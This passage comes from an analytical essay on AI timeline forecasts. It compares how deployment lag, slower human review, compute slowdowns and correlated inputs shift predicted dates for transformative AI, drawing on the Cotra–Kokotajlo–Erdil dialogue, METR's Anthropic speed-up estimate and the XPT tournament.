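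In 2023, Habryka moderated *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each estimated how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

The question was about when AI could do these jobs, so the time companies would take to replace workers did not count. Views on lag still affected the answers. Cotra took the slow arrival of useful AI products partly as evidence that AI was less capable than it looked, while Kokotajlo attributed it mostly to deployment lag. Cotra said that the products of 2023 were about what she had expected for 2021. Impressive laboratory results had repeatedly produced less economic value than she expected, so she thought AI might need more scale, or more practical work, before it could replace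 an engineer. Kokotajlo agreed that products had been slow to arrive but blamed the time it takes to fix problems and find customers. He thought that even if AI progress stopped, people would get far more value from existing models by 2030.

Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed that AI laboratories would use AI engineers well before the rest of the economy did. Kokotajlo added that AI could by then do much of the work of fixing problems. Cotra expected a slower start because laboratories would first have to fit the new systems into their existing ways of working, then change how they worked to suit the systems. She therefore doubted that the first system that seemed to do an engineer's job would speed up progress tenfold.

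Erdil gave the most direct estimate of deployment lag. He expected that people would not immediately use even perfect digital copies of a productive person, and he put the delay at a few years, perhaps as long as a decade. That delay would come on top of his 40 years, so it does not explain why his date was so much later than Cotra's. His date was later mainly because he gave compute-based models like Davidson's only a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. He said he would have roughly agreed with her if he had been sure of them.

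The three also disagreed about how to allow for things taking longer than planned. Kokotajlo suggested correcting for this by having forecasters "add three years", while another participant preferred to multiply the whole wait. The choice hardly matters for a two-year wait, which becomes five years if three are added and four if it is doubled, but a twenty-year wait becomes 23 years or 40. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. He did double his shortest scenario, in which he could easily imagine success in 2025, two years away, and set his median at 2027, four years away.

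In comments from early 2025, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become much shorter. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours, and the gains seemed to reach real use after only a moderate lag, though mainly for programmers. She had also expected to have an agent that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She did not have one yet, and took that as some evidence for longer timelines.

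Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. He thought slow public adoption was weak evidence about how close more powerful AI is. Erdil had reduced his median from 40 years to 30. Others in the discussion estimated how long AI's unreliability would delay its practical effects. One thought the delay would be at most one to two decades, and another thought it would be one to five years.

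### What current adoption can show

Many American organisations now use AI, but mostly for a small part of their work. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

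None of these figures measures diffusion share, because a business counts as a user whether one clerk drafts emails with AI or AI handles every order. According to the Census data that Korinek and colleagues used, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms employed about 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues still set diffusion at only 10% of the work AI could affect, because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

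If the 18% and the recent 25% are comparable and about a year apart, an S-shaped curve through them puts AI adoption at half of all businesses in mid-2029 and 90% in late 2034. These dates are rough because the curve is based on only two points, and small differences between the surveys would move the dates by years. The curve also assumes that nearly every business will eventually use AI, and the dates are for first use, which may come long before a business reorganises around AI.

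The larger difficulty is that deployment lag starts when AI becomes able to do a task. A firm that has not automated its accounts may be slow to adopt AI, or it may have found that AI still makes too many mistakes. If AI became reliable enough only last month, the lag so far is one month, however old the technology is. National adoption figures combine tasks that AI has done well for years with tasks it cannot yet do, so they do not measure how long organisations wait once a system is ready.

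Future systems may also spread at a different pace. Much current AI needs an employee to write prompts and check the results. A system that could take over a remote worker's whole job, using the same email and software, might need less reorganisation. But it could meet more resistance from staff and regulators, because it would replace people more directly.

The differences between industries are more informative, since firms everywhere can buy much the same models. Computing and publishing firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as businesses in general. This is partly because AI is better at programming than at most other work, but the difference also fits the argument that AI companies will not have to wait for everyone else. McKinsey's flat figure fits the case for slow diffusion, since buying AI has not yet changed most companies' profits. A single lag for the whole economy would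 probably be too long for AI laboratories and too short for hospitals.

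## How far each kind of adjustment moves the same forecast

Davidson, Kwa and the AI Futures Project each adjusted a different model, so the sizes of their adjustments are hard to compare. This section therefore applies each kind of adjustment to the same invented forecast. Suppose TAI needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than the largest training run so far, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Half of the growth comes from better software and half from larger budgets and cheaper chips. With no adjustment, TAI arrives in four years.

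### One forecast, four adjustments

If organisations need two years to put capable AI to work, the forecaster adds those two years at the end, which lengthens the wait from four years to six. If slow review holds all progress to 75% of the expected pace, the wait becomes 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 years. If people will rely on AI only once it has ten times as much effective compute, the gap grows to 5 OOMs and the wait grows to five years.

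People may also slow only software research, while chip makers and investors carry on as before. If software progress falls by 40%, it adds 0.3 OOMs a year instead of 0.5. Total growth falls to 0.8 OOMs a year, so the wait is again five years. A forecaster who mistakenly applied the 40% cut to total growth would get 6.7 years.

These results depend on steady growth. The next table repeats the calculations for growth that changes after three years, with software still supplying half of it. All figures are in years from now.

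| Adjustment | Steady growth, 1 OOM a year | Growth falls to 0.4 OOMs | Growth rises to 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Two-year lag | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| All progress at 75% of expected pace | 5.3 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Tenfold higher requirement | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Software progress 40% slower | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The higher requirement adds one year to the forecast if growth is steady but two and a half if growth slows. In the slowdown case, developers still need 1 OOM after three years under the unadjusted forecast and 2 under the adjusted one. Growth is then 0.4 OOMs a year, so each OOM takes two and a half years. Developers always gain the extra OOM last, so the delay it adds depends on how fast effective compute is growing by then.

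Slower progress delays the forecast more for a similar reason. At 75% of the expected pace, developers gain only 2.25 OOMs before growth drops, and then must cover the remaining 1.75 at 0.3 OOMs a year. The two-year lag delays the forecast by two years in every case. It is the largest of the four adjustments when growth is steady or speeds up, and the smallest when growth slows.

Growth could plausibly speed up or slow down. In METR's simple model, growth in computing power slows from 2.6-fold a year before 2029 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Gaining an extra order of magnitude from computing power alone would take 2.4 years at the faster rate and about ten years at the slower one.

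Anthropic's progress has sped up for now. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times what it was before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give and that METR's researchers did not fully agree with one another.

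### When computing power causes the delay

A forecast might also slip for reasons other than human delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how much later AI would reach several milestones if companies could no longer expand their computing power as quickly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, at the usual 50% reliability and at 80%.

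In their model, a longer horizon requires more effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends only on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. Once growth has settled, which they expect to take months, the two rates are proportional:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ sets how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one. Slower growth in computing power therefore holds back progress through both training runs and algorithms. Because OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon of its models both grew at steady rates until 2025, Whitfill and colleagues carry the ratio between them forward:

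future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months and compute growth halves after two more doublings. Each later doubling then takes fourteen months. This delays a milestone four doublings away by fourteen months, and one six doublings away by twenty-eight. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of their doublings come after the slowdown.

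Whitfill and colleagues based their actual forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They project that with this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years at 80% reliability, which AI reaches later.

The method works only if a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage, regardless of scale. To test this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used much the same algorithms for each size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for how developers had split compute between parameters and data. The slope seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models. When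 they assumed the flattening would continue, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, so a small uncertainty about the slope can change the forecast more than most human-slowdown adjustments do.

The calendar dates are also becoming outdated, because the horizon has recently been doubling in less than the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues take as their starting trend. If that continues, AI will pass more milestones before any slowdown in 2028, and the delays will be shorter.

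A loss of compute growth can cause a much longer delay than a human slowdown of the same percentage. In the invented forecast, a 40% loss of software progress adds one year. Under this model's assumptions, a 40% loss of compute growth would also slow software by 40%, so total growth would fall to 0.6 OOMs a year and the wait would rise to 6.7 years.

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their model because they treat experiments as the main limit on algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they add staff whose number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could grow much faster than human staff, which would offset more of the loss. Anthropic's recent speed-up is hard to reconcile with a strict link to compute, unless its computing power for experiments grew much faster than its training runs.

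### Friction that the trend already includes

If the growth rate of 1 OOM a year comes from a period when researchers spent a quarter of their time checking work, it already includes the slowdown from checking. A forecaster who cuts the rate to 0.75 OOMs a year to account for that time has counted the same hours twice.

Only a change in the amount of checking should move the date. If checking rises to 40% of researchers' time, the time left for other work falls from 75% to 60%. If progress falls in proportion, growth drops to 0.8 OOMs a year and the wait becomes five years. Deducting the full 40% from growth would instead give 6.7 years. If AI takes over most of the checking and people spend only 10% of their time on it, growth rises to 1.2 OOMs a year and the wait falls to 3.3 years.

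A human-slowdown adjustment is therefore a residual, the delay left after subtracting what the trend, the capability requirement and the milestone's definition already cover. It can be zero, or negative if people are becoming less of a bottleneck. To estimate it, a forecaster has to know which years the trend covers and how people worked in those years. Halstead's concern in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's judgement could limit uplift more than it has so far is about a residual of this kind.

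The choice of years used to measure the rate now makes a large difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's findings that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the same were true in the invented forecast, multiplying the older rate of 1 OOM a year by 1.7 would give a wait of 2.4 years. Using the recent rate of 1.9 OOMs a year without the multiplier would give 2.1 years. Multiplying the recent rate by 1.7 would give 1.2 years, but this would count AI's help twice, since the recent rate already includes it.

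The 1.7x figure already reflects the time Anthropic's staff spend supervising AI, so only heavier supervision, at Anthropic or at other companies, would justify a further deduction. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic.

### Inputs that move together

Forecasters' simulations often draw each uncertain input independently. Suppose a forecast requires 4 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth, and computing power and software will each add either 0.3 or 0.7 OOMs a year, with equal chances. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are slow and the wait is 6.7 years. If slow compute growth always brings slow software growth, because laboratories can run fewer experiments, that chance is 50%. Average growth is 1 OOM a year in both cases, but the link between compute and software doubles the chance of a long wait and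 also the chance of a short one.

Kwa drew most of the inputs to METR's simple model independently, so the model may understate the chance that automation is slow and software improvements are hard to find, a combination that puts the date after 2036. If each had a 20% chance, independent draws would produce both 4% of the time, compared with 20% if they always occurred together. They might have a common cause, for example if researchers have already found the easiest improvements and automated the easiest tasks.

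A forecaster who makes an adjustment by hand can miss the same kind of link. Customers who adopt AI slowly also spend less on it, which leaves developers with less money for chips. A forecaster who expects slow adoption might overlook this and only add two years to the invented forecast, for a total of six. If the lost revenue cut compute growth by 40%, and software growth fell by the same proportion, the capability would take 6.7 years to arrive and wide use would take 8.7.

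The remedy is to start with the cause of the delay and change every input it affects. Whitfill and colleagues do this when they tie algorithmic progress to compute, and they note that hiring probably depends on the same investment. Even unrelated adjustments should go into the calculation together. With all progress at 75% of the expected pace and a tenfold higher requirement, the wait is 6.7 years, slightly longer than the 6.3 years from adding the separate delays.

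### Dates for different milestones

Two forecasts may differ only because their definitions differ. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). After METR's report on Anthropic, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. By November, all of its forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do the best researchers' whole job, in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much.

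In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which put his median at about the end of 2028. By November, his median had moved into 2027. The change looks very small if the November date is compared with his August date for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone.

The revision also shows that many human-slowdown adjustments are small compared with other uncertainties. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model settings had implied less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group's methods still give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028, while the full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up.

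A forecaster can avoid false comparisons by making sure two dates refer to the same milestone before subtracting one from the other. If only one forecast covers deployment, the forecaster needs to state an estimate of the deployment lag, and the result is no more certain than that estimate.

### What a forecasting tournament disagreed about

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making and discussing forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the institute put some of these forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. They kept Epoch's compute requirement because the tournament had no question about it.

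| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for TAI, model with their inputs | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050, model with their inputs | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070, model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070, their own forecast | 13% | 25% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070, their own forecast | 3.75% | 16% |

The median was 2036 with Epoch's inputs. Most of the difference between the models' dates came from the superforecasters' lower estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress. Epoch expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Some teams thought budgets had already levelled off or that companies had been spending to show off.

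The larger puzzle is why both groups gave TAI a chance about 49 percentage points lower than the model did when run on their own inputs. The gap barely changes if the model uses only the inputs of people who also answered the later survey about TAI.

Slow adoption could explain some of the gap, but a twenty-year lag would account for only about a third of it. In the survey, TAI meant that world output in one year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the Direct Approach forecasts when the capability will arrive. If wide use always came twenty years after the capability, the model's chance of TAI by 2070 would equal its current chance of the capability by 2050, which is 38% with the superforecasters' inputs and 49% with the experts'. Both figures are still far above what either group believed.

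Answers to the survey's AGI question support the same conclusion. The question covered AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour, or a comparable transformation. Each group's probability of AGI was at most about 9 percentage points higher than its probability of TAI. If deployment lag accounted for all of that difference, it would explain less than a fifth of the gap. People could also slow the research that leads to AGI, but nobody asked the forecasters how much they had allowed for that.

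They probably rejected the model's assumptions, including its claim that a large enough training run would produce TAI. They also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while specialists in the field gave 24.6%. Better organisations or faster reviewers would not have corrected this error, because it was about what AI can do.

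The answers were not fully consistent either. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", defined separately, would exist by 2060. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to human delay would be counting disagreements about definitions, scaling and growth as slow adoption.

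### The adjustments side by side

The last column of the next table gives changes to different milestones, so its figures should not be added or ranked.

| Model or forecast | What changes | How forecasters set the value | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Judge slowdown factor | Staff poll | Median from 2033 to 2039 or 2076 with lower factors |
| *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* | Growth of spending and algorithms | Tournament forecasts | Median from 2036 to 2052 or 2065 |
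| Davidson, takeoff model | Length of takeoff | By eye | Median from 2.9 to 3 years, 90th percentile from 12.5 to 20 |
| METR, simple model | Share of research left to people | Educated guesses about uplift | None given separately; median in 2032 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Effect of early automation | New model structure and corrected code | About 2 years later |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Unknown errors and limited data | Judgement | Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 |
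| Halstead, August 2026 | Overconfidence in the model | Judgement | Chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI's effect on the pace of progress | METR's study of Anthropic | Kokotajlo's Superhuman AI Researcher from about the end of 2028 to 2027 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Diffusion share | Three assumed curves | 60% diffusion almost 8 years later on the slowest curve than on the fastest |
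| Erdil | Deployment lag | Judgement | A few years, perhaps a decade |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute growth, not human delay | OpenAI's spending projections | One-month horizon 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% |
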